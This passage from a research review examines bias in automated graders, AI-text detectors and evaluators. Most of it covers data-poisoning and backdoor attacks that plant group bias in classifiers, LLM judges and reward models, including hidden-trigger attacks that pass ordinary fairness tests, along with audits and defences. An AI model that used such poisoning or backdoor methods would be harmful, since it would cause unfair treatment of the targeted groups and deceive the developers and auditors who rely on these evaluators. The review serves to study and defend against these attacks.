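Copies and paraphrases add little new information to the program's training data. BRIDGE did better on average than real answers and did not reduce accuracy, but on one question the gap grew slightly more with BRIDGE than with no extra examples. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

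Errors can cancel in Wang and colleagues' measure, so a value near zero doesn't show that the program has stopped marking strong learners down, although they interpret it that way for another question. If the program wrongly lowers 3% of learners' answers from the top score and wrongly raises another 3%, it adds nothing to the gap, but the strong learners have still lost marks. The method also assumes that content and style can be separated, which is reasonable for a science answer but not for a test of writing.

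### Penalties for style

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) explicitly told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B not to count style when grading. The researchers wrote answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while trying to keep the content the same. The models scored every version from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost.

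| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Style had little effect in maths and programming, where only one of 12 conditions showed a significant penalty. Most maths answers received nearly full marks whatever their style, which left little room for a difference to appear.

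The essay result is harder to interpret, because there were only 20 essays and rewriting an essay in a casual tone can also weaken its argument. Independent readers could have checked whether the versions were equally persuasive. Even so, non-native phrasing lowered scores more than grammar errors did in both models, although the models had clear instructions to ignore both.

### Detectors of machine-written text

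Some schools also run essays through detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Students whose essays are wrongly flagged may be accused of cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, but rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders.

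The likely cause is that many detectors treat low perplexity (highly predictable text) as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words in predictable combinations. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as machine-written.

Later work shows that a detector can avoid this bias. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, using a carefully balanced sample of writers. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Their training essays came from the same test as the essays they checked, which gave them an advantage over a general-purpose detector that has to judge any kind of student writing.

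## Data poisoning that makes a model unfair to a group

Most of the unfairness described so far arose by accident, but an attacker who can alter a model's training data can create it on purpose. Research on data poisoning has mostly dealt with attackers who want a model to make more mistakes. If those mistakes affect everyone, the developers will probably notice that accuracy has fallen. An attacker who wants an unfair model instead tries to widen the gap in how the model treats two groups while keeping overall accuracy close to normal.

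Data poisoning can make a model unfair to a small group without changing its overall accuracy much, because a small group has little effect on that accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people take a test, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and half of each group deserves to pass. A perfectly accurate model would pass 50% of each group. The table shows what happens if poisoning makes the model fail 100 people who deserve to pass.

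| Who wrongly fails | Overall accuracy | Pass rates (A, B) | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people in B | 99% | 50%, 40% | 0.80 |
| 90 people in A and 10 in B | 99% | 49%, 49% | 1.00 |
| 100 people in A | 99% | 48.9%, 50% | 0.98 |

The loss of accuracy is one percentage point in every case. When all the errors fall on B, however, the ratio drops to 0.8, and one more wrongful rejection would fail the four-fifths rule. More generally, if a group makes up a share $s$ of the population and both groups start with pass rate $p$, wrongful rejections that lower the group's ratio to $\rho$ reduce accuracy by

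$$s\,p\,(1-\rho).$$

For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a ratio of 0.8 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. Favouring the majority is far easier to notice, because reaching 0.8 by passing unqualified people in A would take 1,125 wrongful passes and lower accuracy by 11 points.

Reporting pass rates by group would expose the attack if the group is large enough. With 1,000 people in B, chance typically moves the pass rate by about 1.6 points, so a 10-point drop stands out. With only 50 people, chance typically moves it by about 7 points, so the same drop could be due to chance.

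### Attacks on tables of personal data

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied an attacker who can add records to the training data. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the existing data and the model. In the black-box version, the attacker has only similar data, and has to prepare the poison on a substitute model. The attack increases the quantity

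$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\ell(x_i,\text{pass})+\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{j\in A}\ell(x_j,\text{fail}),$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups and $\ell(x,\text{pass})$ is the model's loss if the right answer for person $x$ were a pass. The sum is large when the model fails people in B and passes people in A, whatever they deserve.

The researchers tested the attack on 2,000 artificial records and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether police will rearrest a person within two years. Both versions of the attack widened the gap in favourable predictions and affected accuracy less. A standard attack meant to reduce accuracy affected fairness much less. The black-box attack became erratic once the poisoned share passed about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poisoned data made for logistic regression also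 worked well on support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but less well on decision trees and random forests.

On the artificial data, the gap widened mainly because the model wrongly favoured more people in the advantaged group, while it rejected slightly fewer qualified people in the disadvantaged group. An auditor who looked only for wrongful rejections would have missed the attack.

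Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, attacked a different quantity, the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d(x_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for a person in A and 0 for a person in B, $\bar z$ is the average of $z$, and $d(x_i)$ is positive if the model passes the person and negative if it doesn't. Suppose each group has two people, at distances 1 and −1, so the covariance is 0. If the people in A move to 2 and 0 and those in B to 0 and −2, the covariance rises to 0.5. Earlier researchers had kept this covariance small to make classifiers fair, but the attack increases it. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about unfairness compared with ordinary errors.

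The same study introduced "anchoring" attacks, which don't maximise a formula and run faster. All the attacks had to get past a filter for unusual records. The researchers tested them on three datasets, with gender as the group attribute: COMPAS, German Credit (good or bad credit) and Drug Consumption (whether a person has ever used cocaine). The covariance attack widened the gaps between men and women most. An attack aimed only at accuracy greatly increased errors but had little effect on fairness. Mehrabi and colleagues also report that their attacks usually beat the one by Solans and colleagues, but they tested only the formula from that attack, inside a different attack method.

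### How much accuracy the attacks cost

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, a paper from November 2025, give figures for their own attack and for the anchoring attacks on the same three datasets. Their attacker can see the whole training set and add up to as many records as it already contains. Besides the gap in pass rates, they measured

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,B)\big|,$$

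which compares pass rates separately among qualified people ($y=1$) and unqualified people ($y=0$) and takes the larger gap. The table shows changes in percentage points for logistic regression when half of the final training data was poisoned. The anchoring rows use a version selected to keep accuracy high.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Gap in pass rates | Gap among equally qualified people |
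|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | anchoring | +2.5 | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| German Credit | Chan and Tong | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Drug Consumption | anchoring | −5.7 | +18.4 | +25.1 |
| Drug Consumption | Chan and Tong | −24.4 | +78.7 | +83.4 |
| COMPAS | anchoring | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| COMPAS | Chan and Tong | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

At this dose, Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by between 4 and 42 points across the four types of model they tested. Few developers would overlook most of those losses, although Chan and Tong call the attack stealthy. The older anchoring attack on COMPAS is better evidence that a hidden attack is possible, since it widened the gap among equally qualified people by 34 points with almost no loss of accuracy. On a decision tree trained on the same data, however, it made the gaps slightly smaller.

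Extreme unfairness is hard to hide in these datasets because it makes the model inaccurate. Chan and Tong prove that, with unlimited poisoned data, a naive Bayes classifier would predict the favourable outcome for everyone in the advantaged group and nobody else. Based on their figures for how many people in each group actually have that outcome, such a model would be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS, 59% on Drug Consumption and 62% on German Credit.

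All these results come from small tables with 8 to 58 features per person. German Credit has only 800 training records, which leaves about 200 people for testing. Roughly 23 of those would be qualified members of the advantaged group, so a different decision about one person changes that group's rate by four points. The models are also simple, and the data record each person's gender in a column. A program that scores essays or comments has to infer the group from names, dialect or other cues. The experiments show that the attack is possible in principle, but we can't predict from them how much poisoned data it would take to bias a large language model. It is also unclear how many real attackers could write half of a training set.

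### Why fairness constraints and poison filters can backfire

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that training a model under a fairness constraint made it more vulnerable to poisoning. The attacker tried to reduce accuracy by choosing which genuine records entered part of the training set and, in some cases, also changing their labels. The more strictly the researchers enforced equal error rates across groups, the more accuracy the model lost.

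Such a constraint gives a small group's error rate as much weight as a large group's. In the example of 10,000 people, 100 false records would make up 17% of the apparently qualified people in B but only 2% of those in A. The model may therefore become less accurate for the majority in order to satisfy a constraint that a few false records have distorted. It also satisfies the constraint only on the poisoned training data. On clean test data, some constrained models were less fair than models trained without a constraint. Chan and Tong did not test their attack on models with fairness constraints.

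Filtering out suspicious training examples can also harm small groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined this with photographs of birds and celebrities' faces. It first tested methods that protect minorities without knowing which group each example belongs to, by finding examples that a model struggles to learn and giving them more weight. The methods selected 93% to 97% of the images from the smallest group, such as water birds photographed on land, but also 98% to 100% of the poisoned images. In one case, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

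Poison filters look for similar signs and delete the examples that show them. Accuracy for the worst-off group was 41% when a filter removed minority images along with the poison, and 55% when the researchers kept those images. Combining a filter with a method that protects minorities did not solve the problem. These attacks were meant to cause errors rather than unfairness, and the data were images. If the same happens with text, a filter could delete the few top-scoring science answers by English learners and make an automated grader less fair, even if it stopped the attack.

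Other defences apply when several organisations train one model together and share updates instead of data. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that increased disparity by up to 90% in this setting, and reports that FairFed, an existing fairness method, did not contain it. *Fairis* proposes a rule for combining the updates that provably limits an attacker's influence. The rule can't help a developer who trains alone on text from the internet.

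### Poisoning public text

Word embeddings are usually trained on text from public sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, which outsiders can add to. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed that an outsider can control which words an embedding treats as similar without touching the program that uses it. An attacker who knew a random tenth of the victim's text did almost as well as one who knew all of it, and poisoned text prepared for one embedding algorithm also affected another.

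One experiment tested whether a job applicant could raise a résumé's rank in recruiters' searches by adding text to Wikipedia. The researchers built a search engine for about 2,000 résumés and tested it with about 700 queries based on job titles. The engine added related words from a GloVe or word2vec embedding to each query. When it added one related word per query word, the attack moved the median rank of the attacker's résumé from 103 to 6. With five related words per query word, the median rank moved from 111 to 14. A few hundred additions to Wikipedia were usually enough for the attack to work on GloVe, while word2vec was more resistant.

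The researchers also tested a defence that deletes improbable sentences from the training text. It failed because they could make their additions look about as natural as genuine sentences. Even a filter strict enough to remove most of the genuine text did not stop the attack.

Schuster and colleagues did not measure effects on demographic groups. Someone with the same access could presumably move a group's names away from words for skills, and the work that traced embedding bias to its documents suggests that a few articles can have a large effect. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that changing an embedding's associations doesn't reliably change the decisions of programs built on it. The résumé attack worked because the search engine used neighbouring words directly.

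### Gender bias planted in sentiment classifiers

A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. If the trigger is an identity cue, the backdoor is a form of group bias that ordinary accuracy tests will miss. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) tried to make film-review classifiers treat praise of male actors as negative. Their attacker can edit some of the training reviews and their labels.

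They tested seven types of model on IMDb, a set of 50,000 film reviews, and on a smaller set of single sentences. The attack succeeds when the classifier labels a positive review containing the trigger as negative. The table gives results for IMDb with 10% of the training data poisoned. "Synonym" means that the test used an adjective that did not appear in the trigger during training. "Paraphrased" means that a program had reworded the whole review.

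| Model | Change in accuracy | Success, same wording | Success, synonym | Success, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −3.7 points | 100% | 21% | 27% |
| LSTM (an older neural network) | −3.1 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | −0.4 points | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| RoBERTa | −1.0 points | 100% | 100% | 11% |

With the original wording, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa when only 3% of the data was poisoned, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. Paraphrasing defeated most of these attacks. On the single-sentence dataset, the LSTM never learned the backdoor. Nearly all the published success rates for the original wording and for synonyms are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy tested only 33 reviews for each of those results. A rate of 100% on so few reviews is consistent with a true rate of about 90%.

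Yavuz and Gursoy interpret the attack's success with synonyms as evidence of general gender bias, but they did not repeat the test with praise of a woman. The attack's success rate on BERT stayed at 100% even with adjectives quite unlike the original, so BERT may have learned to recognise the rest of the sentence. If it also rejected reviews that praised an actress in the same words, the attack would have planted a reaction to one phrase instead of a bias against men. A counterfactual test that changed only the actor's gender could distinguish these two possibilities.

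The study tested no defences. It cites FABLE, a 2023 attack by Liang and colleagues that used fairness-related triggers against detectors of abusive language, which are a closer parallel to the evaluators that moderate websites.

### Biased language models and two defences

The attacker may also be the company or person who builds the model. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a builder who controls the whole training process and then shares the model online. They trained versions of the 2023 model Llama 2 to write negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. These are topics rather than demographic groups, so it is unclear whether the results extend to groups.

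GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The original Llama 2 7B scored 0.13. Virtual Prompt Injection, on average the strongest of the five attacks, raised this to about 0.5. It worked about as well with 5% of the training data poisoned as with all of it, and the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at 46%.

Planting a positive bias was much harder, and no attack lowered the negativity score below 0.10. The original model was already positive about all three topics, which left little room for change. It also assigned the positive training answers lower probability than the negative ones, which may have made the positive answers harder to learn.

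They then tested two defences. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a second, trusted model, and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns an unusually high probability. The table shows their effect on the more successful version of Virtual Prompt Injection, averaged over four shares of poisoned data.

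| Measure | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity about abortion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Negativity about Joe Biden | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Negativity about OpenAI | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| MMLU score | 46% | 33% | 46% |

CROW removed most of the bias about abortion but made the model more negative about Biden and OpenAI. It also lowered the MMLU score by 13 points. It worked better against some of the weaker attacks. CleanGen brought the score on every topic close to the original without reducing general ability, but it requires enough memory to run two models at once.

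The test was unusually favourable to CleanGen, because the trusted model was the same Llama 2 from which the researchers had made the biased version. A defender who had that model could use it instead. In practice, the trusted model would probably be a different one, whose ordinary word choices differ more from the suspect model's. It might also have the same group bias, in which case the comparison would not reveal the bias.

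## Poisoned judges and reward models

A poisoned evaluator can do wider damage than a poisoned chatbot that misleads its users, because developers use the evaluator's scores to rank models, choose among answers and train new models. One compromised judge or reward model can therefore pass a bias on to other systems even if nobody tampered with their own training data.

Suppose a language model includes some feature in a share $p$ of its answers, and an evaluator always ranks answers with that feature first. If a developer generates $N$ answers to each prompt and keeps the evaluator's favourite, the share of kept answers that have the feature is

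$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=0.2$, the share is 59% for four answers and 97% for sixteen.

An evaluator can spread bias even when no one has attacked it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited the reward models that developers use to improve image generators. Optimising images for high rewards disproportionately sexualised women, reinforced gender and racial stereotypes and reduced demographic diversity. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from human preference data into the reward models used to align video generators.

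### A judge that favours one developer

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who develops a language model and wants an LLM judge to overrate it. The paper considered three levels of access to the judge's training. At the weakest level, the attacker can only publish text on the web and hope that the judge's developers collect it. At the middle level, the attacker is a dishonest annotator who can also choose the scores attached to the text. At the strongest level, the attacker controls the whole training set or distributes a finished judge for others to download.

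The main experiments used a judge built on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, to score answers to 80 questions from 1 to 5. The researchers had tampered with 10% of the judge's training data. The answers were poor, and GPT-4o mini gave them an average score of about 1.6. The table shows the poisoned judge's average scores for the most successful version of the weakest attack and for the same version at the other levels. The last column gives the change in score, before merging, for two other versions.

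| Attacker's access | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After merging | Change in two other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 2.38 | −0.31, −0.05 |
| Annotation | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.60 | +2.25, +0.33 |
| Model weights | 1.51 | 4.90 | 1.62 | +2.23, +2.94 |

Tong and colleagues report that web text alone inflated scores by 20%, which is a rise of about one point expressed as a share of the five-point scale. The rise appeared in only one of the three versions, so this is thin evidence that an outsider can corrupt a judge through web text. There is strong evidence, however, that a dishonest supplier of model weights can do so. Tong and colleagues say that, with full access, tampering with just 1% of the data tripled the score from 1.4 to 4.6, although their detailed results show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54.

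An ordinary accuracy check might miss the attack. Before poisoning, the judge gave the same score as GPT-4o mini 42.5% of the time, and poisoning lowered this agreement by only 2.6 percentage points on average. But the change ranged from −22.5 to +12.5 points, so some poisoned judges would have looked suspicious.

The best defence in the study was model merging, which averages the parameters of two models built from the same original:

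$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac12\theta_A+\tfrac12\theta_B.$$

One of the two models scored single answers and the other compared pairs. Although the researchers had poisoned both, merging them nearly restored the original scores after the two stronger attacks. Merging had no effect on the weakest attack and worked less well when the judge compared answers. With full access, poisoning raised the win rate of the attacker's model in these comparisons from 23% to 95%, and merging reduced it only to 59%.

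### Favour to a developer and harm to a group

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong and colleagues describe poisoning as both a security and a fairness problem, and warn that a poisoned evaluator may treat targeted groups unfairly. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, Dhamala and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues on generated text, and Chen and colleagues on biases in human and LLM judges. Those works show that language technology can treat groups unequally, but they do not study poisoning. The experiments in *BADJUDGE* measure how much poisoning favours one developer's model and, in some tests, harms a competitor's, but none measures harm to a demographic group.

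The warning is plausible, since a judge can learn to react to an identity cue as it can to any other feature. Testing it would require two judges, one trained on the tampered data and one on the original data. Both would take the same counterfactual test. If $J_p$ is the poisoned judge, $J_c$ the clean one, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ the two versions of a text, the effect of the poisoning is

$$\big[J_p(x_a)-J_p(x_b)\big]-\big[J_c(x_a)-J_c(x_b)\big].$$

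If the clean judge already scores group B 0.2 points lower and the poisoned judge scores it 0.9 points lower, the attack added 0.7 points to the gap. To check that the judge had learned to react to the group and not to one phrase, the experiment would also need several training runs, an equally irrelevant cue that names no group, and identity cues in new wording. Measuring the wider damage would require training a language model on the judge's scores and testing how that model treats the group.

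The closest experiment on a scorer targeted graduates of one university. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tampered with 1% of the training data for a résumé screener built on Llama 2 13B. The screener rejected 27% of 100 suitable résumés from Stanford graduates, but only 2% of the same résumés with a different university. The selection-rate ratio is 0.73 / 0.98, or about 0.74, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the university were a demographic group. In a separate test, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who had given their ethnicity as South Asian, and few of the same questions from other patients. This result shows that a small amount of tampered data can produce discrimination against an ethnic group, although the chatbot is not an evaluator.

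The best evidence on reward models is still Gaebler and colleagues' experiment with reversed preference labels. It used only 400 comparisons, many of them altered, so it does not show how a small amount of poisoned data in a large dataset would affect a reward model.

### Why a planted bias can look like an accident

A reward model learns which features predict a human choice, whatever the reason for that choice. Suppose that in $n$ training pairs only one answer has an identity cue, the answers are equally good, and raters choose the one with the cue half the time. An attacker adds $m$ pairs in which the answer with the cue always wins. That answer now wins a share

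$$p=\frac{n/2+m}{n+m}$$

of the pairs, and the Bradley-Terry loss gives the cue a bonus of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\Big(1+\frac{2m}{n}\Big).$$

Suppose an attacker adds 100 pairs to a dataset of 10,000. If only one of the two answers has the cue in 5,000 of the original pairs, the bonus is only 0.04 points. If that is true of 200 pairs, the bonus is 0.69. The same amount of poison has a much greater effect on a cue that is rare in the data, such as a minority dialect. If the answer with the cue always lost in the added pairs, the cue would get a penalty of the same size.

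The formula does not depend on who supplied the pairs. If honest raters had chosen the answer with the cue in 200 of 300 pairs, the bonus would also be 0.69.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) shows that a small amount of skewed data can bias a reward model. A model built on Llama 3 8B preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. After the researchers added data that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the training set, the rate rose to 77.5%.

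A reward model can be poisoned even when the labels are correct. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but a reward model trained on its rankings chose the one with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. When people ranked answers, their choices followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1's.

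Choosing the highest-scoring answer also amplified nine other biases, including claims that one gender is superior. Amplification stopped when answers with and without the bias were equally good. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality to bias, and leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Such a link could affect dialect if, for example, a language model wrote worse answers in African American English (AAE) because its training data contained little AAE. Raters who judged only quality would then train the reward model to score mainstream English higher.

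A counterfactual test can detect such a preference but not its origin. For instance, Demir and colleagues found that their reward model preferred prompts about men and white people, but their scores cannot show whether this preference came from the raters, the underlying language model or tampering.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue using image classifiers that no method can separate planted features from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. An attacker can add hats to training photographs of cats so that a classifier later mistakes other things with hats for cats, but a tennis ball has a similar effect on classifiers trained on an unaltered dataset. Their own detector assumes that the planted feature is the strongest one in the dataset. This assumption might not hold for a planted group bias if, say, the evaluator had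 an even stronger accidental preference for long answers.

Whether a bias is accidental or planted makes no difference to someone who receives an unfair score, but it affects how developers fix it. If the bias is accidental, they may need better instructions for raters or more balanced examples. If someone planted it, the developers also need to find that person's other contributions. Records of who supplied each example would help, because the developers could retrain the evaluator without one contributor's data and see whether the bias shrinks.

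### How much poisoned preference data is enough?

Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor in a language model and another in which attackers succeeded by reversing 0.3% of the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that misleading a model may take many added preferences. These findings need not conflict, since it should take less data to attach a response to a rare feature than to overturn a preference that thousands of genuine examples support. In one test by Hahm and colleagues, amplification emerged when the biased answer won in 5% of pairs, the largest share they tried.

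Checks on human annotators may not catch poisoned preference data. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotation platforms test workers with questions whose answers are already known. An attacker who submits misleading examples with correct labels can pass that test. The same study found that training on clean preference data weakened a bias planted earlier in an image generator. Poisoning the preference data removes this protection, and each round of training against a slightly skewed reward model can strengthen the skew.

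Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine tested a dialect as the trigger in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). They poisoned two small Llama 3.2 models during instruction training, so this is evidence about text generators, not judges. The table gives a toxicity classifier's scores for the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to prompts in AAE and in mainstream English.

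| Share of poisoned data | AAE prompts | Mainstream English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.33% | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.66% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.31% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 35.1 | 4.5 |

The largest dose made answers to AAE prompts far more toxic, but two of the smaller doses made them less toxic. Variation between training runs may explain some of this unevenness, and the 5% dose used a smaller clean dataset than the other three. The experiment shows that poisoned data can make a model respond more harmfully to prompts in a particular dialect, but it doesn't establish how much poisoned data is needed to do this reliably.

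### Audits that would reveal a planted group bias

If a planted bias is always active, an ordinary counterfactual test should find it. Swapping the university was enough to reveal the résumé screener's bias. But the auditor has to test the right cue, and measuring overall accuracy would not help.

A backdoor can hide a group bias from this kind of test. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) poisoned text classifiers so that they treated groups about equally on ordinary text but discriminated when the text met a hidden condition. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the target group and other groups for classifiers built on Llama 3 8B.

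| Task and target group | Clean classifier | Poisoned, ordinary text | Poisoned, condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, comments on Jewish topics | 2.0 | 2.1 | 42.8 |
| Sentiment, sentences about women | 2.1 | 2.4 | 55.9 |
| News topic, articles about Asia | 0.3 | 0.9 | 76.5 |

All three poisoned classifiers would pass a test that used only ordinary text. In the first, the hidden condition made the classifier label toxic comments about Jewish topics as harmless, so Jewish people would face more abuse. These classifiers are automated evaluators, so *BadFair* measures a planted demographic bias in an evaluator, though not in an LLM judge or a reward model.

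Programs that search for backdoors did little better. On a mixture of 50 clean and 50 poisoned classifiers, two detectors were right 54% and 58% of the time, although both exceeded 94% on backdoors that affected everyone alike. Searching separately within each group raised one detector's accuracy to 70%, but that test covered only 20 classifiers, so the detector got 14 right, compared with about 10 expected from guessing.

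Comparing a suspect model with the model it came from can reveal more. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for owls in one small language model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. An AI auditing agent that did not know what to look for found the preferences in 37% and 33% of its sessions. The researchers then attached a small trainable module to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect one, by reducing

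$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original+module}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' word probabilities are. The module is too small to copy every difference, so it mainly captures the most consistent one. The hidden preference then begins to appear in answers on unrelated subjects. With the module, the same auditing agent found the preferences in 70% and 100% of sessions. A second agent found them less often, but its rates also rose, from 13% to 30% and from 17% to 67%.

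The method might also expose a planted group bias, but Talaei and colleagues did not test this. It requires access to the original model, and it would miss any bias that model already had. Auditors who suspect discrimination also have an advantage, because they know to test for race, gender and dialect, whereas nobody would think to ask a model about a topic as arbitrary as owls.

Researchers can also search for unknown biases in the evaluator itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's choices and keeps those that pass counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six features that a language model might exploit to earn undeserved rewards. Fifty pairs might not include a rare dialect, so a search for group bias would need a sample chosen for that purpose.

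Even an evaluator that passes a counterfactual test can spread bias. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models, and all four preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar. But when the researchers used these reward models to select answers from the tampered language model, the word became more common, because that model's better answers contained it. An audit should therefore cover both the scores an evaluator gives and the answers it selects.

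The result of that check can depend on the tool used. In the dialect experiment, the toxicity classifier gave some poisoned models low scores even though GPT-4o found racial stereotypes in their answers. Abbas and colleagues had given GPT-4o a list of stereotypes to look for, which may have led it to find more of them.

### What defences cost

Many defences look for unusual text, which is not always malicious. Tong and colleagues tested a detector that flags words which make a text much less predictable. In the best of three tests, it flagged 94% of poisoned inputs but also 82.5% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were poisoned, it would flag about 94 of those and 8,168 harmless ones, so only 1.1% of the flagged inputs would be poisoned, compared with 1% if inputs were picked at random. The researchers argue that flagging or rewriting harmless text is unfair, because a judge should assess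 the text that a person wrote.

They did not break down the false alarms by dialect, but *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found that tweets in African American-aligned English had higher perplexity (were less predictable) than white-aligned tweets for every size of the Gopher language model. Larger models predicted both kinds better, but the gap did not close. A filter that removes text above a single perplexity cut-off would therefore tend to remove more African American-aligned English.

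Some safety training makes the problem worse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined methods that make a language model less likely to write toxic text. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless white-aligned tweets but quadrupled it on text that mentioned minority identities. With more detoxification, perplexity on African American English (AAE) rose to as much as 400 times that on white-aligned English. A poison filter that relied on such a model could delete nearly all the AAE in a dataset.

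*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives the clearest measurement of how unequally a simple filter can delete text. It examined the list of offensive words that developers used to clean C4, a large collection of web text. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a program estimated each document's dialect. The filter was not a defence against poisoning.

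The effect on second-language writers is harder to predict, and none of these studies measured it. A filter that removes unpredictable text might keep essays like the predictable ones in Liang and colleagues' TOEFL sample but delete essays with many grammatical errors.

Safety filters differ in how they treat dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators with harmless prompts in several English dialects. PromptGuard blocked 44% of the prompts in African American English and 20% of those in standard English, while SLD blocked at most 1% of either. Random typing errors did not have the same effect as dialect, and there was almost no gap for Indian English. A filter trained only on standard English did badly on some dialects, but recovered when trained on equal amounts of each dialect.

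Some defences change the evaluator instead of removing text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with an irrelevant feature was rejected, which reduced the models' mismatch with human preferences. Developers could also retrain on pairs with identity cues, provided the cues appeared equally often with better and worse answers, as in Kumar and colleagues' repair.

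Merging models also leaves people's text unchanged, but it may fail when every model has learned the same bias. When Hahm and colleagues averaged reward models trained on the same skewed preferences, the share of answers containing "AI" still rose to 100%. Two other methods held the share to 59% and 67% but lowered quality. The resulting language models beat the original in 64% and 70% of comparisons, while averaging produced models that won more than 90%.
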